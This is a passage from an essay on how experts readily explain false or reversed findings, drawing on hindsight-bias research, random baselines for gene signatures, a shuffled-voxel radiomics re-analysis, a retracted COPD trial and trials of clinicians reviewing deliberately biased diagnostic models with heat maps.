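Because of illusory correlation, having the expert look through some cases for the pattern is an unreliable check. An expert who has just explained why a pattern should exist is prone to see it whether or not it is there, so counting the cases would be safer.

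### What expertise adds

Suppose an expert knows a number of mechanisms, each with a 5% chance of fitting any given false finding, and suppose for simplicity that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one mechanism fits is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of mechanisms. Someone who knows 10 of them can explain about 40% of false findings, and someone who knows 50 can explain about 92%.

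Expertise can also make people stricter about whether a mechanism fits a finding. If the person with 50 mechanisms is strict enough that each fits only 1% of false findings, the chance that at least one fits a given false finding falls to about 40%, the same as for the novice. Which effect is larger probably depends on the field. An engineer can reject some findings outright because they violate conservation of energy, but medical knowledge seldom rules a finding out.

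There is direct evidence that medical training does not get rid of hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias Among Physicians Weighing the Likelihood of Diagnoses*, Arkes and colleagues (1981) used much the same design as Fischhoff, giving 75 practising physicians the same case history and four possible diagnoses. One group did not know the answer, and each of four others heard that a different diagnosis was correct. Physicians who heard that one of the least likely diagnoses was correct thought it far more probable than those who had heard nothing.

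Experience seems to help a little. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a review of 122 studies, found a smaller effect among people familiar with the kind of task. But experts can know a subject well without being familiar with the task. A cardiologist who has read thousands of heart scans may never have reviewed a machine-learning model.

Knowing more can also raise people's confidence faster than their accuracy. In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments*, Stuart Oskamp (1965) had 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, read about a real patient in four instalments and answer the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him after each one. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, when guessing would have scored 20%. The extra details gave them more to build a story from but barely improved their predictions.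 Hindsight bias may add to this, since *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) classes it as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn.

### Scientists who blame the method

People who have watched scientists at work describe them as less gullible than all this suggests. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent long periods in molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994) took a similar approach in a leading immunology laboratory. One reason for going there was that some experiments on ordinary people had found that they ignore results that contradict their hypotheses, while others had found that they concentrate on them.

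In *Theory and data interactions of the scientific mind* (2004), Dunbar, Jonathan Fugelsang and colleagues report that more than half of the molecular biologists' results did not match their predictions. The scientists usually suspected the method first, for example a contaminated sample or the wrong conditions. They tended to change their theory only after they got the unexpected result again.

This is good practice, and almost the opposite of explaining a surprising finding on sight. But "something went wrong with the experiment" is itself an after-the-fact explanation, and an extremely flexible one, since something could always have gone wrong. It was useful because the scientists could test it in the lab. Repeating the experiment with a fresh sample taught them something either way, and more if the result persisted.

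The suspicion was also selective, because nobody has a reason to look for contamination when a result matches the prediction. A laboratory that works this way will catch errors that produce surprising results but miss many that produce expected ones.

These biologists had committed to a prediction, so they knew when a result was unexpected. They had also run the experiment and knew many ways it could fail. A doctor who receives a model's findings from a data science team, by contrast, may have made no prediction and may not know how the team assembled the data. The doctor's expertise is in medicine, so a medical explanation will come to mind more readily than a fault in the code.

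### Researchers who can tell which findings will hold up

The strongest evidence for expert judgement comes from forecasts of replication. Before a team repeats a published experiment, other researchers estimate the chance that the result will replicate, either in a survey or by betting in a small market. *Predicting replicability* (2021), by Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, combines four such projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the findings replicated. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the findings, and the surveys for 71%.

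If we take replication as a rough stand-in for truth and assume the markets' errors were evenly split, 73% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, much better than the 1.19 in the worked example. But that would only raise a finding's chance of being true from 5% to about 12%, so it's more useful for sorting published papers than for approving the output of a broad search.

These forecasters knew the original result and had often read the published explanation for it. So people can still doubt a finding when they know it and have an explanation for it. That knowledge may still have made some of the forecasters too optimistic. In a 2016 project on 18 economics experiments, the market put the average chance of replication at about 75%, but 11 of the 18 (61%) replicated. However, in a 2018 project on 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the average forecast was almost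 exactly right.

Cancer researchers did much worse. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 196 of them to predict the results of repeats of well-known laboratory studies. On average they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats that had reported results by then found one. Five is a small sample, but nothing here suggests that skill at predicting results carries over from one field to another.

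Part of the forecasters' success comes from evidence unrelated to whether a finding makes sense, because they could see how many people took part in the original experiment and how strong the statistics were. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) reports how well 233 people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 studies would replicate. Accuracy was 59% for people who read only a plain description and 67% for people who also learned how strong the original evidence was. On the same rough assumptions as before, those are likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 2.0.

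So a result's plausibility is, on its own, some evidence that it will replicate. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), which repeated 100 psychology experiments, found that more surprising results were less likely to replicate, with a correlation of about −0.24. Munnich and colleagues' participants seem to have expected this pattern. In the first experiment, for each of the four studies, people who found the result more surprising gave it a lower chance of replicating, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.47.

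This helps explain how both bodies of evidence can be right. An expert's surprise is informative because it reflects a comparison between the finding and everything the expert knows. Finding an explanation then makes the surprise fade without any new data. Forecasters have to quantify their doubt, whereas experts who have to say why a pattern makes sense have a reason to dismiss their doubt. The same doctor could therefore do well at the first task and badly at the second.

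## Convincing explanations of random and reversed results in biomedicine

Biomedical papers usually explain their results, but readers seldom learn whether a false result would have been explained equally well. We can find out in a few cases where researchers simulated data with no real signal, repeated an analysis on random genes or scrambled scans, or discovered after publication that their code had reversed the result.

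### Stories about genes that selection never favoured

Biologists often search a species' DNA for genes that natural selection has recently favoured, then look up what the candidate genes do. If the functions fit the species' history, as cold tolerance would in flies that moved north, the biologists tend to take this as a sign that the search worked.

In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) tried this on simulated data without selection. They generated 100 samples of fruit fly X chromosomes in which genetic variants spread or vanished purely by chance. The simulation followed the population history that biologists infer for European fruit flies, including a recent crash in numbers. The team then scored 10,000 points along the chromosome with SweepFinder, a widely used program for detecting traces of selection, and kept the top 0.5%. A fixed cutoff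 like this always produces candidates, and here it produced an average of 43 genes per sample, all of them false positives.

The next step was enrichment analysis, which checks whether a list of genes has more with a given function than you would expect by chance. The functional categories come mainly from databases such as the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. In 77 of the 100 simulated samples, at least one category was significantly over-represented, and 16 samples had more than ten such categories. The same procedure found nine in real flies from North Carolina, well within the range for the simulated samples.

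Pavlidis and colleagues then took the three highest-scoring genes from one simulated sample and searched the literature for reasons selection might have favoured them when flies from Africa settled in Europe.

| Gene | What earlier studies had found | The story |
|---|---|---|
| CG15211 | It is less active during starvation, and its activity depends on light | Europe's different daylight and habitats put pressure on the gene |
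| CG8188 | It interacts with two genes that other searches had reported as favoured | It helped flies adapt through its effect on important genes |
| CG6788 | It takes part in the immune response, and its activity varies with what the larvae grow in | Changes to the gene helped flies cope with a new environment |

The second story shows how much freedom researchers have in explaining a result. Pavlidis and colleagues found no direct evidence that selection had favoured CG8188, so they based the story on the seven proteins it interacts with. The third gene is also active in the male reproductive system, so a story about mating would probably have worked as well as the one about immunity.

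Their argument is essentially the one about likelihood ratios. Most genes do something important, so it may be no easier to find a sensible story for a favoured gene than for any other. They write, "A null hypothesis for what 'makes sense' does not exist."

The three genes were the top scorers rather than the easiest to explain, which makes the exercise fairer. But Pavlidis and colleagues deliberately wrote the stories themselves and did not show them to other biologists. We therefore know that stories could be written for all three false positives, but not how many specialists would have believed them.

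### How far statistical correction helps

If you test 1,000 gene categories at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance. Researchers correct for multiple testing by requiring stronger evidence the more categories they test.

After-the-fact explanation works well even on lists of genes picked at random. *Benchmarking multiple gene ontology enrichment tools reveals high biological significance* (De Oliveira, Gomes and Feltes, 2026) tested 12 popular enrichment tools on random lists of 50 to 500 human genes. Before correction, the tools found over-represented categories in these lists. Correction removed most of them, though two tools, ClueGO and goana, still tended to return some.

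Yet Pavlidis and colleagues had also corrected for multiple testing, and 77% of their samples still produced a significant category. This was partly because their software corrected separately for each database it searched, which leaves more chances for a false positive. When they gave it lists of 50 randomly chosen X-chromosome genes, 34% of the lists produced at least one significant category.

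The remaining gap arises because the search's false positives clustered along the chromosome, where neighbouring genes often have related functions. The team also tried a search method that spread the false positives more evenly, but 83 of the 100 samples then had a significant category. They think this happened because long genes are more likely to contain a false positive, and some functions involve mostly long genes.

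So correction protects against random lists of genes, which are not what a flawed search produces. To see what the search's mistakes look like, researchers have to run the whole procedure on randomly chosen features or scrambled data, where there is nothing to find. The result is called a random baseline.

Some evidence suggests that biologists can tell results for random genes from real ones by eye. *Medical Subject Heading (MeSH) annotations illuminate maize genetics and evolution* (Beissinger and Morota, 2017) reports an enrichment analysis of 1,500 random maize genes. Several terms were significant, but they had no overwhelming theme, unlike the terms for many of the real gene lists. A statistical measure of similarity between the lists supported the same conclusion. However, Beissinger and Morota knew which list was random when they looked for a theme.

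Beissinger and Morota were less strict with two odd results from their real lists. Genes that breeders had selected for seed size were linked to shoots, and genes selected for the number of ears were linked to endosperm, the food store inside a seed. They were tempted to dismiss both results as spurious but decided both had plausible explanations. Breeding for larger seeds had also changed the plants' leaves and stalks, and breeding for more ears had changed the size and number of kernels.

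These explanations are more believable than the fly stories because other researchers had measured the changes in the plants in the same breeding populations. But those measurements don't show that these particular genes caused the changes. The ear list had only 62 usable genes and the significance threshold was lenient, so chance remains a good explanation.

### Random genes that predict survival

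A pattern can also be real while the explanation for it is unsupported. Cancer researchers often study a process such as wound healing in animals or cultured cells and find a set of genes, called a gene signature, whose activity changes with it. If the signature predicts how long patients live, they often conclude that the process matters in human cancer.

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) applied this reasoning to signatures unrelated to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, another from the brains of mice that had lost fights with other mice, and a third from skin cells taken from different parts of the body. All three predicted survival in a widely used set of 295 breast cancer patients.

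Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. To count as better than random, a signature had to outperform 95% of the random sets. Twenty-eight of the 47 failed, and 11 of those did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival at the 5% significance level.

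Random sets of genes can predict breast cancer survival because tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more deadly, and cell division is linked to the activity of a huge number of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from 131 genes whose activity in normal tissue tracks that of PCNA, the gene for a protein involved in copying DNA. In the breast tumours, 58% of all the genes measured were correlated with the index, so a random set of 100 would include 58 of them on average. Each may be a poor guide to how fast a tumour is growing, but combining them strengthens the signal they share, and larger sets do this better.

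When the team statistically removed the index from the data, both the published signatures and the random ones lost nearly all their connection with survival. Deleting the genes known to be involved in cell division, as some earlier researchers had done, does not rule out its influence, because so many other genes carry the same information.

An oncologist could easily explain why a stem cell signature predicts death, for example by saying that stem cells help tumours regrow after treatment, and this may be true. But Venet and colleagues also generated random gene sets matching the sizes of 1,890 signatures from a general database, and 77% of these random sets predicted survival. Even if every signature of a process that matters predicted survival, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.77, or about 1.3. So the prediction is almost no evidence that stem cells matter, however good the biological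 explanation is.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a 2013 paper about one such signature, objects that the three odd signatures were weak predictors. They separated patients into groups whose death rates differed by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, while the median factor for the published signatures in the same patients was 3.8. The paper also objects that a biological signature has to predict in the right direction, while a random set is counted as a success in either direction. It estimates that requiring the right direction would cut the random successes by half, or by three quarters for signatures that include both more active and less active genes.

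The objection about direction is fair but isn't enough to support the argument, because a quarter of 77% is still about 19%, far more than the 5% expected at the usual threshold. The 2013 paper also objects that Venet and colleagues tested the three odd signatures on only one group of patients, and that random signatures should fail on others. But Venet and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a second group, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best random ones. A random set that measures cell division should also work in new patients, because cell division predicts their survival too.

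Random signatures may predict outcome unusually often in breast cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a similar test with over 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted outcome in all three patient groups tested, and none of those did so in a fourth. This test was stricter than the one in breast cancer, but the difference in results is very large, and nobody could have predicted it from the biology. Each dataset therefore needs its own random baseline, including when the claims being checked come from an AI research agent.

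The breast cancer signatures may still be useful to doctors. Venet and colleagues stress that a signature can predict accurately without revealing anything about how the disease works. They also note that they have not shown that cell division drives the disease, since cell division is also only correlated with survival.

### A signature of tumour texture that mostly measured size

Radiomics is the practice of calculating hundreds of features from medical scans, many of them invisible to a doctor, and using them to make predictions. *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) describes in detail one of the field's best-known results, published by Hugo Aerts and colleagues in 2014. Aerts and colleagues began with 440 features and kept four, meant to capture a tumour's brightness, shape and texture. They fitted these to the survival of 422 lung cancer patients. The resulting signature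 predicted survival in three other groups of patients, two of which had head and neck cancer, with a C-index between 0.65 and 0.69. Like the similar AUC, the C-index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Later studies confirmed the signature in three more groups.

The usual explanation was that the signature captured how varied a tumour's tissue is. The 2019 review *Computational Approaches in Theranostics* still describes the signature this way and mentions a link between it and patterns of gene activity. The explanation makes medical sense, because a tumour with many kinds of cell is more likely to contain some that resist treatment.

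To test this, Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, kept the outline of each tumour but shuffled the voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image. Shuffling destroys any texture. For head and neck cancer, a model built on the same four features had a C-index of 0.64 with both the real and the shuffled scans. Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64. Aerts was a co-author of this re-analysis.

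Putz and Fietkau explain how features that were supposed to measure other things ended up measuring tumour volume. The brightness feature, for example, squares the brightness of every voxel in the tumour and adds up the results, so a bigger tumour tends to get a higher score. Three of the four features had correlations with volume between 0.76 and 0.99. Aerts and colleagues had picked features that predicted survival and stayed stable when someone repeated the scan or redrew the tumour's outline. Features that actually measured volume were likely to pass both tests.

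Testing the signature on six groups of new patients had not revealed the mistake, because bigger tumours are more dangerous in every hospital and the signature was bound to keep working whether or not texture mattered. Repeating the study could rule out noise, but not show whether the signature depended on texture or on tumour size. Scrambling the voxels was a way to find out, because it should have made a signature that depended on texture perform worse.

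Putz and Fietkau think Welch and colleagues went slightly too far in calling the signature a mere stand-in for volume. In the 2014 paper, adding the signature to volume raised the C-index a little in each of three groups, from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68. Welch and colleagues also used different software and a different set of head and neck patients. In their own analysis, compactness, or how spherical a tumour is, predicted survival independently of volume. But compactness measures shape, so this result doesn't support the explanation based on texture.

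### A trial with its groups swapped

In the cases so far, the reported pattern was noise or had the wrong explanation. A coding error can also reverse a result, as Lazarsfeld deliberately reversed the findings in his list about soldiers.

In 2018, *JAMA* published a trial by Hanan Aboumatar and colleagues of a programme for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that often puts them back in hospital. The trial randomly assigned 240 patients in Baltimore to usual care or three months of support from specially trained nurses, who helped them and their families manage the illness. Patients in the programme appeared to have about half as many hospital stays and emergency visits.

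The true result was the reverse. In their *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019), the team explain that someone had swapped the two groups when recoding their labels from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1. The analyst had run some test programs, but their output did not show which group was which. *JAMA* retracted the paper and published a corrected version, Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues (2019), *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program*.

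| | Published in 2018 | Corrected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| COPD-related hospital stays and emergency visits per patient, programme | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| The same, usual care | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Quality of life | Better with the programme | No significant difference |

The quality-of-life result changed partly because of a second mistake. The team had given the worst possible score to some patients who died after the six-month study period, when they should have treated those scores as missing.

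The explanations for the 2018 result were detailed. According to AJMC's *Intense Support for Hospitalized Patients With COPD Results in Fewer Readmissions* (2018), the researchers suggested five features that may have made the programme more effective:

- Nurses began talking to patients about managing their illness while they were still in hospital, which may have made them more engaged.
- Patients kept in touch with the same nurse for three months, which may have helped them build a relationship.
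- Support at home or by phone reached people who were too ill to go out.
- Nurses could adapt the programme to each patient's needs.
- Nurses encouraged patients to contact a clinician as soon as they showed signs of getting worse.

An accompanying editorial by Rinne, Lindenauer and Au (2018) also discussed what might have contributed to the programme's success. These suggestions were all hedged and reasonable, but the programme had not succeeded.

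Some of the suggestions fit the true result about as well. A patient who calls a clinician at the first sign of trouble may get treatment early enough to stay out of hospital, or may be sent to an emergency department for symptoms that would have passed. A nurse in regular contact with patients may likewise prevent some crises and notice others that would have gone unreported.

The experts still looked for explanations after the correction, but they treated the corrected result more cautiously than the false one. In the abstract of the corrected paper, the researchers describe the result as "unanticipated" and call for further research into the reasons. They also ran a new analysis, which they labelled exploratory, to see whether the programme had affected some kinds of patient differently. *Unexpected Harm From an Intensive COPD Intervention* (2019), by the same three editorialists, discusses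 factors that could have contributed to the extra hospital visits.

The 2018 result was unsurprising, because the programme was meant to keep people out of hospital and seemed to have done so. The result would therefore have passed a plausibility check. If the code had swapped the groups in a trial where the programme really worked, the programme would have appeared harmful, and someone would probably have checked the labels. Johns Hopkins, where the team worked, now compares the group labels with the original assignments at the beginning and end of every trial analysis, whatever the result.

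Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi made a similar mistake in a 2012 study of personality and political attitudes, reading liberal answers as conservative ones. The original paper linked conservatism to psychoticism, a trait that includes tough-mindedness and impulsiveness, and explained that tough-minded people could be expected to hold conservative views, especially on the military. After the correction, higher scorers on the trait were more liberal. That is also easy to explain, since low scorers tend to be conventional. The study's main argument, that personality does not cause political attitudes, did not depend on the direction of the link. Hatemi and Verhulst (2015) also corrected the description of the scoring in a related paper to state that higher values mean more liberal attitudes.

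### Why these cases do not give a rate

The worked example depended on the share of false findings that experts can explain, and we can't estimate that share from famous mistakes. If a coding error produces an absurd result, someone will probably notice and fix it before publication, so the errors that reach a journal are mostly those whose results seemed plausible. Some of those are still in the literature because nobody has rechecked the code. We would see a few embarrassing retractions whether experts can explain 20% of false findings or 95%.

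Venet and colleagues measured how often random genes predict survival, and Pavlidis and colleagues measured how often a search of data with no real signal yields a significant category. Neither group measured how often an expert who did not know the truth would accept the result.

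## Clinicians judging what a diagnostic model relied on

Researchers can test how often experts accept a false result by showing clinicians a diagnostic model that the researchers know is flawed. The clinicians usually see an image, the model's diagnosis and some indication of what the model relied on, then decide whether to believe the diagnosis. In one large trial, indicating what the model relied on did very little to protect clinicians from biased models, though other trials have found that it makes doctors more accurate.

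### What a heat map leaves out

An attribution tool typically lists features from a patient's records with a score for each. For an image, it usually produces a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the model's output.

Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps, starts from the coarse grid into which a neural network condenses an image. The network has learned to detect many visual patterns, and it records how strongly each one appears in each cell of the grid. Grad-CAM then calculates

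heat in a cell = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here A₁ is how strongly the first pattern appears in that cell, w₁ is roughly how much the model's score for the diagnosis would rise if the pattern were stronger, and n is the number of patterns. The chest X-ray network used in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) had 1,024 patterns and a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Because the formula adds all the patterns together, the heat map shows that a cell mattered but not which of the 1,024 patterns made it matter.

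Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam base much of their argument on this gap in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They discuss a heat map for a chest X-ray that a model had labelled as pneumonia. The brightest region contained cloudy lung, which a radiologist would look for, but also part of the heart's border and an artery. The model might have relied on any of these, or on a texture produced by the X-ray machine, and the heat map could look the same in every case. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used themselves.

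That assumption is an after-the-fact explanation, and a bright patch over the lungs is weak support for it because many flawed models would produce one too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends these tools but acknowledges a study in which they produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers tested a model's performance thoroughly, though they accept that heat maps can help developers look for faults.

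A list of features is easier to interpret, since each feature has a name. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. Anyone who works in a hospital can explain that priests are often called to patients who are already expected to die, and this explanation is almost certainly right. It also helps clinicians foresee that the model may fail if visiting habits change. But few features are this easy to interpret.

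### A trial with deliberately biased models

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether this review works. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states.

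Each participant was asked to read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were likely causes. The first two cases came without model predictions, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that the next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. At random, 226 participants were assigned to see heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

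One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained this model to predict age, so its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, over the bones and not the lungs. The researchers meant the fault to be obvious.

The table gives the accuracy of the clinicians' diagnoses, based on the figures in The Hospitalist.

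| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | |
| Standard model | about 76% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | about 77% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | about 62% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | about 64% | −9.1 points |

The biased models misled clinicians mainly into diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the strange heat maps and stop relying on the predictions, and was surprised when they did not.

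If the heat maps had helped clinicians recognise a bad model, they should have made a much bigger difference with the biased models than with the standard one. They added 1.5 percentage points with the standard model and about 2.3 (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) with the biased ones. The heat maps may therefore have helped moderately with the biased models, but very probably did not make up for the whole loss.

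Nobody in the trial asked clinicians to explain the strange heat maps, so the results do not show that they invented reasons for them. Some may have ignored the maps, and others may not have understood them. Some might have reasoned that weak bones are a sign of frailty and that frail people often get pneumonia. Others may have thought that pneumonia was plausible in someone over 80. All of these would lower accuracy in the same way, but they call for different remedies. Training in how to read a heat map would help someone who misunderstood it, but perhaps not someone who understood it and explained the fault away. Researchers could tell these groups apart by asking participants, before they gave a diagnosis, what the highlighted region meant.

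The clinicians were also poorly placed to spot the bias, since each saw only three biased predictions. Someone with a few hundred predictions in a spreadsheet could have seen that the model diagnosed pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80. Sánchez (2026) makes a similar point in *Augmentation or erosion?* about a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, but clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not judge its overall performance.

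### Shortcuts in real X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues built their biased models on purpose, but models trained in the ordinary way can have similar faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way to find out what such models relied on.

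As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The team took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online images, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The models did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models had the same problem.

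The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, because the two sources used different styles of marker. Other bright areas included arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A doctor could have found a medical reason for some of these. COVID-19 can damage the heart, for example, so a bright heart outline might have looked like a discovery. DeGrave and colleagues thought it more likely that the two sources had positioned their patients differently.

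They tested some of these suspicions by editing the images. Giving an X-ray the style of marker more common among COVID-19 patients raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. Like the shuffled tumour scans, these experiments could have shown that the suspicions were wrong.

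DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It altered the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. The diagnostic models had probably learned to use some real signs of disease along with the shortcuts, so a heat map centred on one patient's lungs would have been little reassurance about the model as a whole.

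As with the tumour signature, testing a model at another hospital may not reveal the problem. Neural networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken almost anywhere, so if more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use sex to predict the disease at either one.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should use explanation tools before a model reaches patients. This is compatible with Jabbour's result because the two groups had different tasks. DeGrave's team was looking for faults, had thousands of images, and could change an image and rerun the model. A clinician with one patient and one heat map cannot investigate the model this way.

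Medical experts may be more useful when a team is putting the data together. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast, in four sets of COVID-19 X-rays. The search found both in the set assembled by computer scientists and neither in the three curated by medical professionals. Those three sets may still contain other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish COVID-19 images from one of them, and the models they trained on the Spanish data also did badly on data from elsewhere.

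In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained simple neural networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Whether someone eats beans is not visible in their knees, but X-rays contain traces of things that vary with diet, such as where the patient was treated. Hill and colleagues could not remove these traces just by preprocessing the images.

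A plausibility check is enough to reject these models only because nobody would believe that a knee shows whether its owner drinks beer. If the networks had used exactly the same shortcuts to predict gout, a painful joint disease linked to alcohol, an AUC of 0.73 would look like a modest medical discovery, and a specialist could suggest several early joint changes that the models might have detected.

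### A panel that looked beyond medicine

Oran Lang and colleagues tried to make expert interpretation more careful in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024). Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to make a prediction from medical images.
2. Train an image generator that takes guidance from the first model.
3. Find the visual attributes that most affect the first model's predictions, and generate versions of the same image with each attribute stronger or weaker.
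4. Show these images to a panel of experts from several disciplines, who suggest what each attribute might mean.

This partly answers Ghassemi and colleagues' objection, because the experts see what changes in the image, not just where. If the generator makes a heart larger and the prediction changes, heart size is a much better candidate for what the model relied on than image texture.

The team applied the method to eight prediction tasks, using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Many attributes were signs doctors already knew, such as cataracts and enlarged hearts. Others reflected confounding, where something outside the disease process is linked to both the image and the outcome. For example, underexposed chest X-rays made one model more likely to predict an abnormality, and eye makeup made another more likely to predict low levels of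 haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

The makeup result shows why it helps to have people on the panel who think about more than physiology. Women wear more eye makeup than men and have lower haemoglobin on average, which is probably enough to explain the result. A specialist in anaemia, asked for a medical reason, might instead have suggested that anaemic people use makeup to hide how pale and tired they look. That explanation is sensible, and a panel that heard no other might have accepted it.

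Lang and colleagues treat the panel's interpretations as hypotheses, which seems right, and say that their method cannot establish causes. Some attributes were new to the experts but physiologically plausible, including differences between the retinas of men and women. However, the method's four steps include no random baseline for the panel's judgements. The team could add one by training a model on scrambled labels and showing the panel that model's attributes without saying where they came from.

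### Evidence that explanations help

In the debate about medical AI, a "post hoc explanation" means the output of an attribution tool, not a reason an expert gives. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these outputs only approximate what a model does but, like Oh, reply that human experts' explanations can be unreliable too.

Their better argument is that explanations sometimes improve results. They cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the model's predictions. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

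The difference from Jabbour's trial may come from the task. Lung lesions are visible, so a radiologist can look where the heat map points and check whether a lesion is there. In Jabbour's trial, the heat maps pointed to bones, and the clinicians had to work out that the model was using something irrelevant. The participants differed too, since Senoner's were specialists in reading such images and Jabbour's were mostly general hospital clinicians.

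Specialists do not always benefit, though. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

Written explanations can help radiologists diagnose more accurately. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer with little or no explanation.

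Some of that 7.2-point advantage may not come from the explanations. It shrank to about 2.5 points when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the time the radiologists took and the length of the texts. GPT-4's diagnoses were also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75%).

Kayser and colleagues separated the quality of an explanation from the correctness of the diagnosis. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, which was correct 70% of the time. Depending on the set of images, the suggestion came with a heat map, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was.

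Written explanations on their own made participants rely on the model too much, and adding a heat map reduced this. When the model was wrong, a poor explanation helped participants notice, so they were paying some attention to the content. But a correct explanation of a wrong diagnosis misled them. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly, and persuaded participants to agree. So checking each statement in an explanation is not enough, because every statement can be true even when the diagnosis is wrong.

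A trial has to include wrong advice to test whether explanations help clinicians recognize it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. Explanations that led clinicians to accept any advice, right or wrong, would also have improved accuracy in that trial.

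### Whether doctors resist better than the public

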